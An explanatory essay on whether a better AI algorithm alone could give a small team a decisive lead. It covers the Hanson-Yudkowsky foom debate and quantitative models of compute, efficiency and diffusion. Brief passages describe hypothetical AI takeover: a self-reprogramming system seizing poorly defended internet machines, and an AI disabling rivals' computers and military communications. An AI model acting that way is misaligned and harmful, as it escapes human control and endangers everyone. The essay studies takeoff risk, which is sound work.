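# Whether a better AI algorithm gives a decisive advantage without compute and data

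## The argument and the dispute it answers

People who study the arrival of very powerful AI have long disagreed about whether a single team with a good idea could overtake everyone else. Some expect the decisive step to be a discovery about how to build minds, and think whoever makes it first could gain a large lead over the rest of the world, however small the group. Others reply that such a discovery is of little use without the computers, data and engineers to exploit it, and that by the time a small team has gathered these, its better-equipped rivals will probably have the discovery too. If they are right, new ideas mostly help developers who already have these resources.

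### Basic terms

An algorithmic insight is a new method (an architecture, a training procedure, a way of using data) that gets better results from the same resources. The transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, is an example. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. If a thousand chips each perform 10^14 operations a second for a million seconds (about twelve days), they perform 10^23 FLOP in total.

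Models improve with compute in a fairly regular way, and researchers describe the improvement with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. In a common form, L = kC^(−b), the model's prediction error L falls as a power of compute C. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent.

A scaling law describes one algorithm at a time. To compare algorithms, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the algorithm's efficiency: E = A × C. A run of 10^23 FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the old one counts as 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The factor of three is the new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it.

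Complements are inputs that raise each other's value, so more of one is worth little without the other. A second oven doesn't help a bakery that has run out of flour. Efficiency and compute are complements in the formula above because they multiply.

Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A firm would have one if its AI could disable every rival's computers and every army's communications before anyone could respond. Commercial success, such as selling the best chatbot for six months, falls far short of this. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do during it, as well as how long it lasts.

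### The debate of 2008 to 2013

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could "go foom", meaning improve its own design, use the better design to improve itself further, and soon leave everyone else far behind. They debated again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, the transcript and some later essays.

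The two agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking. When someone in the Jane Street audience asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future would let its owner take over the present world, Hanson said he had no doubt it would. They disagreed about whether anyone could develop such a machine alone.

Yudkowsky thought a better algorithm could give a decisive advantage without superior compute and data. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which a small team, much like the AI projects of the day, finds new deep insights, combines them with published work, and builds a system smart enough to reprogram itself. He guessed from his reading in cognitive science that the field needed about ten more insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson objected that a box that started out knowing almost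 nothing would need many architectural advantages to beat the world. Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough. His main evidence was that chimpanzees do no science, even though they have almost the same brain areas as humans and the two lineages have evolved separately for only about five million years.

He also thought the team would not need great resources. He suspected that a mind roughly comparable to a human one could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, because the brain is badly designed and neurons fire slowly. He called this a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. If the system needed more hardware, it could rent a bigger cluster or take over poorly defended machines on the internet. He wrote that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas hominid brains took about five million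 years to grow fivefold. The system could get data by reading the internet, and before long it would do its own engineering.

Yudkowsky also did not expect rivals to benefit from one project's gains, because the AI projects of 2008 had such different architectures that an improvement to one program was useless in another. He expected secrecy to limit the spread of gains too. He told the Jane Street audience that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs.

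Hanson began with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools, then using those tools to build better ones still. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on the most important technology of their time. Yet the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that the output of Engelbart's team did not feed back strongly enough into the team's own ability, whereas the output of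 a program that rewrites itself would.

This dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence is like. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. Hanson compared it to New York City, which is better than other cities in thousands of little ways that nobody can point to all at once. He said that a new city built in the desert with a better street plan would attract few people. He thought that what a mind knows matters more than its general architecture. In his summary after the debate, he wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that future superintelligences will get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

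Hanson also expected ideas to leak. Employees change jobs and go to the same conferences, and firms that settle in Silicon Valley accept some leakage of their own secrets in return for other people's. A team may have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but if they have thirty that it lacks, its overall advantage may stay small. Hanson conceded that if only a single insight matters, one team is more likely to have it alone for a while. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many insights are needed, since a small team in a basement could hold ten but not ten thousand. Yudkowsky replied that the National Security Agency keeps its secrets, and that many teams in the history of technology got far ahead. Hanson thought those teams got ahead in narrow areas, whereas an AI built in a basement would have to get ahead in everything.

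Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about a case Hanson raised, in which engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software. An emulation that is almost right is useless, but a correct one works as well as a person, and its owner can copy it. If computing is already cheap when engineers complete the technique, the first team to succeed can run many copies and may gain a large lead. Hanson thought computing would more likely still be too expensive for that. But his exception shows that his general view depends on resources being scarce when the idea arrives.

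Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, in the same volume, gives both men's estimates of the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent. Hanson still thought somebody should work on the possibility.

### What the record since then favours

Language models offer some evidence for each man's position. Yudkowsky later judged that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He thought that systems that generalize had required surprisingly little architectural complexity and had improved very fast as developers added compute. He also said he could now imagine a system reaching human level or somewhat above through scaling, without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary for fast gains. Simple architectures fit his old guess that a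 few insights would be enough, but improvement through large amounts of compute fits the basement scenario much less well, because a project in a basement would be short of compute.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that scores the checkable predictions in the book, comes out slightly in Hanson's favour, and allows for readings that run from a rough draw to a clear win for him. Yudkowsky gets the credit on Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and for expecting AI to come before brain emulation. Hanson gets it on the points that bear most on who profits from an insight:

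- AI projects have converged on neural networks, and to a great degree on the transformer, so an improvement made for text tends to help with speech and images as well.
- People now routinely take parts of one trained model and use them in another, which Yudkowsky had expected to be very hard.
- Progress has needed compute. The retrospective's main example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, whose programmers ran it on graphics chips and could therefore train a much larger network in a week. From then until 2020 the compute in training runs doubled about every six months.

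AlexNet supports Hanson less than this suggests. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built it on hardware a university could afford. It is good evidence that an old idea needed enough compute before it worked, but no evidence that only the rich could supply that compute. Any argument for that has to rest on the much larger training runs that came later. None of these predictions tests the foom itself, because the retrospective covers only what could be checked before superintelligence arrives.

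*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the dispute, gives another reason to discount Hanson. He expected the first powerful AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now than it did in 2008. The essay treats the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano argues that AI companies care a great deal about making their systems useful, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will already have made it. Yudkowsky answers that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than a failed one with four times the wingspan. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Hanson's bet on brain emulation does seem to have gone badly, but the claims that matter here, about leaks and resources, never depended on it.

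### The argument in premises

The complementarity argument keeps Hanson's points about leaks and resources but drops his claim that insights have to be small. In this argument, an incumbent is a developer that already has large stocks of compute, data and engineers, and a challenger is one with far fewer. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date.

1. To turn an algorithmic insight into a frontier model, a developer needs a lot of compute, data and engineering.
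2. A challenger lacks these.
3. A challenger needs time to acquire them, since it has to raise money, obtain chips, hire people and collect data.
4. In that time the insight reaches the incumbents, because somebody publishes it, takes it along to a new job, works it out from the product or finds it independently.
5. The incumbents apply it to the larger stocks that they already have.

Therefore the insight alone does not give the challenger a decisive lead.

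The outcome depends on how long the challenger needs to acquire the resources and how long the incumbents need to learn of the insight and put it to use. Suppose the challenger needs two years to build a cluster and the incumbents adopt the insight after nine months. By the time the challenger reaches the frontier, the incumbents are already there with the same method and more compute. If the challenger can instead rent what it needs within three months, it has about six months before the incumbents use the method too. Whether six months is decisive depends on what its system can do by then.

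Yudkowsky's scenario conflicts with the argument at almost every step. In it, the AI can run on a desktop, so it doesn't need much compute, and it can rent or steal a cluster almost at once. The insight doesn't spread, because the team keeps it secret and different AI designs are incompatible. Incompatibility is now the least plausible of these claims, because most developers work with variants of one architecture. Secrecy is still possible, and so is the claim that very little compute would be enough, for which the researcher Steven Byrnes has given a detailed scenario.

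Money complicates the premise about time. A challenger with a convincing demonstration can attract investors and rent machines from data centres, so it may not have to build its own. But everyone else will also learn from the demonstration that the approach works. Investors will then fund other teams that might copy it, as well as the original team, which will soon grow. Its founders could get very rich without getting close to a decisive strategic advantage.

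### Who gains, as opposed to how much or how fast

The argument is about who gains from an insight and puts no limit on how large insights can be. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 100 could appear next year, and the argument would imply only that incumbents would benefit most from it.

It also doesn't settle how fast AI will advance. Hanson thought that growth might become very fast worldwide, and disputed only that it would be local. He judges a project's speed relative to the economy around it, so a project that needs a year to surge ahead is slow if that economy doubles every month.

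The argument is no reassurance if an incumbent has the insight first. An incumbent already has the compute and data it needs, so it does not face the delay that protects everyone else from a challenger. Its rivals have to rely on leaks and their own research.

In a later forum discussion of Christiano's views, one participant compared AI development with making video games and self-driving cars. A handful of people can make a game that earns tens of millions of dollars, and in extreme cases billions. Makers of self-driving cars must raise billions from investors and spend the money on engineers and hardware before they can produce a car, so they compete over who can better acquire the resources to make one. The participant had some sympathy for the idea that the first transformative AI will resemble a breakout game from a small studio more than a big-budget production, because a new gimmick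 within a small team's reach might have an outsized effect, but granted that a lot of the economy doesn't work that way.

If a better algorithm is enough to take the lead in AI, the next leader could be a group that nobody has heard of, and a government that monitors only the largest data centres would miss it. If taking the lead also requires large amounts of compute and data, there are few candidates, their spending makes them visible well in advance, and a small group's good idea will probably end up in one of their products.

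## How large a lead an insight gives: a worked model

How far ahead an insight puts its owner depends mostly on who else has it. The easiest case to analyse is a gain that every developer shares. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of this case, adapted from earlier work by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe on methods that need less data.

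### What a shared gain does

In this model, a developer invests i dollars in training compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and the algorithm determines how well an AI system trained with that many operations performs, p = f_a(b). Performance as a function of investment is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)). Performance is a directly measurable quantity, such as accuracy on test data. A capability is something the system can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and the system gains it when performance passes some threshold.

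As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

The access effect can be very large. Training a classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

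To show both effects at once, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a middling company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with "Capability X". Suppose, using invented numbers, that X takes 100 units of effective compute, and that the three have 50, 10 and 1. The large investor gets X when methods become twice as efficient, the company after a tenfold gain and the individual after a hundredfold gain. But by the time the individual has 100 units, the large investor has 5,000 and has probably found capabilities that nobody had thought of when X was new.

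So a shared gain gives individuals old capabilities that were once out of their reach, but it doesn't change the order of developers.

### Exceptions

This result assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. None of these assumptions is true, and Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens without them.

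The leaders do better if the model's first two assumptions are dropped. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3. Large investors also employ more researchers, so they often find new methods first, and they have become less willing to publish them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. On this account, secrecy has mostly protected large teams, rather than the small team Yudkowsky expected it to protect.

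A challenger can get close to the frontier by using a model whose parameters were released or stolen, but only as close as that model is. When Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, people who could never have paid for the training run got the resulting model. Stealing a model's parameters would have the same effect.

Some tasks also have a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would add little value. A leader who has reached the ceiling gains nothing more from the performance effect, while the access effect keeps bringing other developers closer.

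Even then, the leader may keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all effect and give the example of Google, which made it harder for users to switch by building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. A small technical lead can also be worth a lot in zero-sum competition, such as trading, where someone whose program is slightly faster than everyone else's can take most of the profit from a price difference.

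Large investors won't necessarily be first to every capability either. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account of the work by Heim and Pilz, concludes that falling costs don't straightforwardly erode the leaders' advantage, but that it is far from clear how competition will develop.

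### A worked example

The model above doesn't quantify a lead, so the numbers here are illustrative. The incumbent starts with 20 units of compute and the challenger with 1. Each year, both multiply their compute by 5 and the methods they share become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold for both.

The 20-to-1 gap is invented, but the growth rates are close to published estimates. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use growth factors of 5 for compute and 2.8 for algorithms in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, with great uncertainty. These rates are averages, and efficiency usually improves through separate innovations rather than smoothly, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) point out in the conference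 version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

After t years the challenger has 15^t units of effective compute. It reaches the incumbent's present level when 15^t = 20. In general, if R is the ratio between the two developers' effective compute and G is the yearly growth factor, then

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G).

In this example, the challenger needs ln(20) / ln(15) = 3.00 / 2.71 = 1.11 years, or about 13 months, to reach the incumbent's current level. The incumbent will also have grown by then, so the challenger stays 13 months behind for as long as both grow at the same rate.

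An insight changes R if only one of them has it. If only the challenger has a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, its 1 unit counts as 10, and R falls from 20 to 2.

| Private insight | Effective compute, incumbent to challenger | Position of the challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 to 1 | 13 months behind |
| Tenfold, held by the challenger | 20 to 10 | 3 months behind |
| Fiftyfold, held by the challenger | 20 to 50 | 4 months ahead |
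| Tenfold, held by the incumbent | 200 to 1 | 23 months behind |

An insight that makes an algorithm ten times better moves whoever has it about 10 months ahead of where they would otherwise be. An incumbent would extend its existing lead by that much, while a challenger would use the gain to catch up.

To get ahead, the challenger needs a private gain of more than 20 times. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the transformer at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and finds no training gain from multi-query attention, a later change to the same design. So the fiftyfold case assumes that one small developer has found an insight as large as the top estimate for the transformer, and that nobody else knows about it.

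The example also favors the challenger, since a project with a twentieth of the leader's compute is too large to be a basement project. A team with a thousandth of the leader's compute would be about 31 months behind. A fiftyfold insight would still leave it 13 months behind, and it would need a thousandfold insight to catch up.

The lead also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew only fourfold a year, the ordinary lag would be about 26 months, and the fiftyfold insight would put the challenger about 8 months ahead. Faster growth shortens leads in months, though more progress happens in each month.

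### How long until somebody copies it

The 4 months in the table are the size of the challenger's lead. How long that lead lasts depends on how soon the incumbent gets the method too. Once it does, its 20 units count as 1,000 against the challenger's 50, so the ratio is 20 to 1 again and the challenger is back to 13 months behind.

The time to copying runs from the discovery until the incumbent has learned of the method and trained a model with it. If this takes three months, and the challenger also needs three months to train its own model, the challenger never leads. If it takes a year, the challenger leads for about nine months.

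The incumbent can catch up by copying only part of the insight. It needs a gain of 2.5, because 20 × 2.5 = 50. A rumour about the general approach might be enough to achieve that gain.

The challenger's best hope is to use its lead to get more compute before the incumbent copies the method. It would have to match the incumbent's stock, which is growing 5 times a year. If the incumbent takes six months to copy the method, the challenger has to multiply its compute by about 45 in that time. If copying takes a year, the challenger has to multiply its compute by 100, and if it takes two years, by 500, or about 22 times in each year. Secrecy therefore helps a small developer much more if it lasts for years than if it lasts for months. Renting would make the increase easier, but only if enough machines are available to rent.

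If the incumbent has the private tenfold method instead, copying it only brings the challenger's lag back from 23 months to 13.

### Who profits from an innovation

Economists have studied this problem in other industries. In 1986 David Teece asked why firms so often fail to profit from the products they invent, and he revised his answer in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*.

His main example is the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to build an image of a cross-section of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company better known for records, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1979. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, lost its market lead within six years, and had left the business after eight. The machine was much more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and a lot of servicing, which EMI couldn't easily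 provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. They took the scanner apart, copied its essential features and overtook EMI.

Teece explains such cases with two main factors. The first is how easy the innovation is to imitate. Coca-Cola has kept its syrup formula secret, while almost anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a method for solving certain optimisation problems. Patents often help less than their owners hope, because rivals can invent around them.

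His second factor is who owns the complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to make money from the innovation, such as factories, distribution and repair services. Some of these are generic, such as a running-shoe factory, which can make a new kind of shoe with little more than new moulds. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops Mazda needed when it started selling cars with rotary engines.

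If imitation is hard, the inventor has time to build or buy the assets it lacks. If imitation is easy but those assets are generic, the inventor can still hire them. The inventor is worst off when imitation is easy and other firms own specialised assets it needs. Teece thinks those firms could take all of the profit in extreme cases.

The challenger's position depends on whether the compute it needs is a generic asset. A small rented cluster looks generic, since many firms offer the same chips and a developer can use them for almost any model. The very large clusters that train frontier models are harder to get, and firms that develop their own AI own much of the capacity. Teece warns that an inventor who relies on a partner for such assets may create a better-placed competitor, because the partner can learn the method and use it with its own assets.

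He also thinks complementary assets matter more once an industry has settled on a dominant design. Before that, firms compete over the product's design, and a newcomer with a good one has a chance. Afterwards they compete on price and scale. By this reasoning, the convergence on the transformer has made it harder for challengers to compete, and a newcomer's best opportunity would be an idea that replaced the transformer.

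Even so, a CAT scanner could not build the service network that EMI needed. If an AI could acquire its own computers as quickly as Yudkowsky imagined, the owners of complementary assets would have much less power over its inventor. Teece's cases are good evidence about firms that have to acquire those assets in the ordinary way.

### Whether efficiency reduces the need for compute

One might still expect better algorithms to help the challenger by making large clusters unnecessary. Many commentators concluded this in early 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that had taken unusually little compute to train. They thought demand for expensive chips would fall if everyone could do more with less compute.

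Epoch AI argues that better algorithms will probably increase spending. They make a very large training run a better investment because the developer can expect better performance from it. They also make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use more of them, especially where AI can replace human labour.

Some defenders of this view appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI doesn't think the analogy settles much. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces energy use, and drivers with more fuel-efficient cars mostly save money, although more efficient water use has often increased total consumption. The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond. If the price of AI halves and customers buy three times as much, their spending rises by half, but if they buy only one and a half times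 as much, it falls by a quarter.

During the deep-learning era, investment in AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms have rapidly become more efficient. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have spent as much or more if algorithms had improved slowly and adding compute had been the only way to make progress.

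Epoch AI also gives a reason why the trend might end. As a share of American GDP, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. Once people have a good phone, they have little use for a second. If demand for chatbots levels off in the same way, better algorithms will eventually reduce spending on compute. But if AI can do most of the work that people do, spending can grow much further before demand levels off, because wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6 percent.

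If the incumbent responds to a shared improvement by doubling its budget and the challenger can't, the ratio in the worked example rises to 40 to 1 and the lag to about 16 months. The challenger falls further behind, even though the improvement has made its models better.

### What a lead in compute is worth

The gap in compute between two developers can grow without the gap in what their models can do growing too. Gundlach and colleagues compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that spends a constant $1,000 on each training run. Hardware and algorithms improve for both, so the meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.9 each year. The frontier developer also keeps increasing its spending, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 14 each year.

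The model then applies a scaling law, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where L is error, C is compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of training can remove. The gap in error between the two developers grows at first because the frontier developer moves faster early on. It later shrinks because the first term approaches zero for both developers as C grows. With these figures, the gap in error peaks a little more than three years after the two start level and then closes, even though the gap in compute keeps growing. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap in error peaks after about ten years.

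The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between models of a fixed price per word and the best available models closed very quickly on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. For models of a fixed size, which is a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learn from their own attempts at problems rather than from human text.

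*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, shows that whether the two developers converge depends on the measure. If a score has an upper limit, such as 100 percent on a test, they always converge eventually. If it has no limit, they converge only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C), which itself grows extremely slowly.

The same improvement can be large by one measure of an ability and small or irrelevant by another. Suppose a task has many independent steps, and one mistake ruins the whole task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has an even chance of finishing about 138. Accuracy per step has risen by only half a percentage point, but the length of task the model can finish half the time has doubled. In chess, programs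 may keep getting stronger indefinitely, but a program on a cheap phone already beats any human, so more strength is useless for that purpose.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that some algorithmic progress reaches everyone. If frontier firms keep more of their methods private, convergence takes longer, but it still happens on the measures that have a limit unless shared progress stops completely. Convergence can at best bring the smaller developer level with the larger one, and at any given moment the developer with more effective compute is still slightly ahead, which is enough to win a contract that goes to the best model.

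During the challenger's four-month lead, 2.5 times the effective compute lowers the removable part of the error by only about 13 percent, given the exponent in the formula above. Most customers might not notice. But a decisive strategic advantage means beating rivals who resist, and a small difference in error can matter much more there. The challenger would have to find a contest it could win with that margin, and win it before the incumbent copied the method.

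## Do better algorithms favour the largest developers?

The worked example assumed that a new method gives every developer the same multiplier. Some methods instead have a scale-dependent gain, meaning an efficiency gain that grows with the amount of compute used. The developer with the most compute benefits most from such a method, even if every developer learns about it on the same day.

The scaling law can be written as L − E = A × C^(−b), where L is the model's error, C is training compute and E is the error that training can't remove. A method that lowers A without changing b saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, while one that raises b saves a larger fraction as C grows.

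Estimates of algorithmic progress have usually relied on the assumption that b stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI models on a common scale, makes this assumption in its main calculation and leaves testing it to future work. If the assumption is wrong, an average such as a threefold improvement per year overstates how much small developers gain.

### The transformer and the architecture it replaced

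The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible.

First they took a very small transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and undid its innovations one at a time. For each, they measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same error. Most changes turned out to matter little:

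- SwiGLU, a newer formula for the output of each artificial neuron, gave a gain of 1.17 times.
- Rotary encoding, a way of representing the order of words, gave 1.44 times.
- AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters during training, gave 1.67 times.
- Rescaling the signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it gave 1.87 times.

The gains didn't multiply, either. Judging by separate tests, four changes that developers had made since 2017 should have given a combined gain of 3.55 times, but together they gave only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't fit the engine, so this test would overrate the modern engine.

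So small improvements could not account for anything close to a 22,000-fold gain. The next experiment compared whole architectures. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture.

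The exponent b was 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without the post-2017 changes had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so the steeper curve seems to come from the architecture itself.

One other change, the switch from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling, had effects that depended on scale, though this was found by calculation rather than experiment. Both are rules for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training data. For ten times the compute, the Kaplan rule of 2020 uses about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data, while the Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases both by about 3.2 times. The Kaplan rule wastes more compute the larger the run, so large developers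 gained most from the switch.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold efficiency gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms, which suit gains that multiply. For a developer training with only 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of algorithmic progress may have given about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware.

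### One published idea, two developers

The two measured figures show how a public idea can widen a gap. Suppose a small developer's transformer just reaches the easy threshold, and a large developer's just reaches the harder one. On the fitted curve, the large developer needs about 27 times as much compute.

While both developers use LSTMs, the ratio of their effective compute is 27 to 1. After the transformer is published and both adopt it, the small developer's 1 unit of compute is equivalent to 7.9 units of LSTM training, and the large developer's 27 units are equivalent to 27 × 29, or about 780. The ratio has risen to roughly 100 to 1, even though both had access to the new algorithm and neither bought more chips. The difference in their models' error also grows, from about 0.77 to 0.90.

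The small developer's lag in months doesn't automatically grow with it. Whichever architecture the two developers share, the small one needs 27 times its present compute to match the large one's current model. But later progress does less to help it catch up. A 20-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 1.3 times a year, compared with the threefold yearly gain assumed for everyone in the worked example.

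Suppose instead that the small developer had invented the transformer and kept it private. Its effective compute would be 7.9, still below the large developer's 27. Once the large developer copied the idea, it would have 100 times the small developer's effective compute. The inventor would then be further behind than if nobody had invented the transformer, though its own model would be much better than before.

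The complementarity argument relies only on incumbents having more compute to apply a leaked idea to. If the idea works better at larger scale, it also multiplies their effective compute by a larger factor than it does for smaller developers.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest of these models had 29 million parameters. By the usual formula for training compute, training it took around 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures assume about 60,000 times more compute than any run in the experiment. Over that range, a small inaccuracy in the exponents makes a huge difference to the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the model's error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

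The comparison with the LSTM is another weak point, because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Older estimates give some support to the fitted curves, which imply a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Two other groups had put it at 60 times and at 20 to 50 times. It seems fairly safe to conclude from this evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not to rely on the figure of 352.

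Gundlach and colleagues found two changes that favoured the largest developers, and those two were responsible for most of the progress. All the other innovations they tested helped small and large models about equally, so even taken at face value, the results don't show that algorithms in general favour the largest developers. The next important idea could be of either kind, and the experiments leave out data selection, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

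Measured algorithmic progress can depend on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. Imagine a developer that trains larger and larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each word. Its methods appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. The apparent improvement comes only from buying more compute, which increases the existing design's advantage over LSTMs. A rival on a fixed budget would not have gained from this kind of progress.

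### Ideas that help at small scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an algorithmic advance compute-independent if it helps about as much at low compute as at high, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little, or even harm, at low compute. From published results, the paper estimates that the transformer was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in training compute and mixture-of-experts a 7- to 11-fold increase. Both are compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances it examined were each worth less than a twofold increase.

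They then tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They calculated each method's gain by dividing the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given error by the number the modified model needed.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
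| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network. FlashAttention reorganises attention, the transformer's central calculation, to suit the memory of a graphics chip. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of operations. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify the attention calculation, mainly to save memory and handle long texts.

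A gain of 3.5 times helps a challenger, because a team can find and test such methods on a few chips and use them at once. The gain also fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. This conflicts with the name "compute-independent" and would help small developers even more if it continued, but two sizes can't establish a trend. The runs were also far too short for the models to finish learning, so the figures partly reflect how fast models learn early in training with each method.

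The evidence on the other side is weaker than it appears. Multi-query and sparse attention did less harm in the larger model, but neither ever outperformed the plain version. The large gains in Sanderson and colleagues' classification therefore come from other people's results, some of which are poor comparisons. The 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two models that differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed the literature on mixture-of-experts and estimated that its training gain was at most twofold.

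### Whether a small team would recognise the idea

Compute-dependent ideas are hard to discover with little compute. A team that tried sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have seen efficiency fall by half, and might sensibly have dropped the idea. If the best ideas look bad in small experiments, small teams will tend to miss them, and Yudkowsky's basement project would be unlikely to have the decisive insight.

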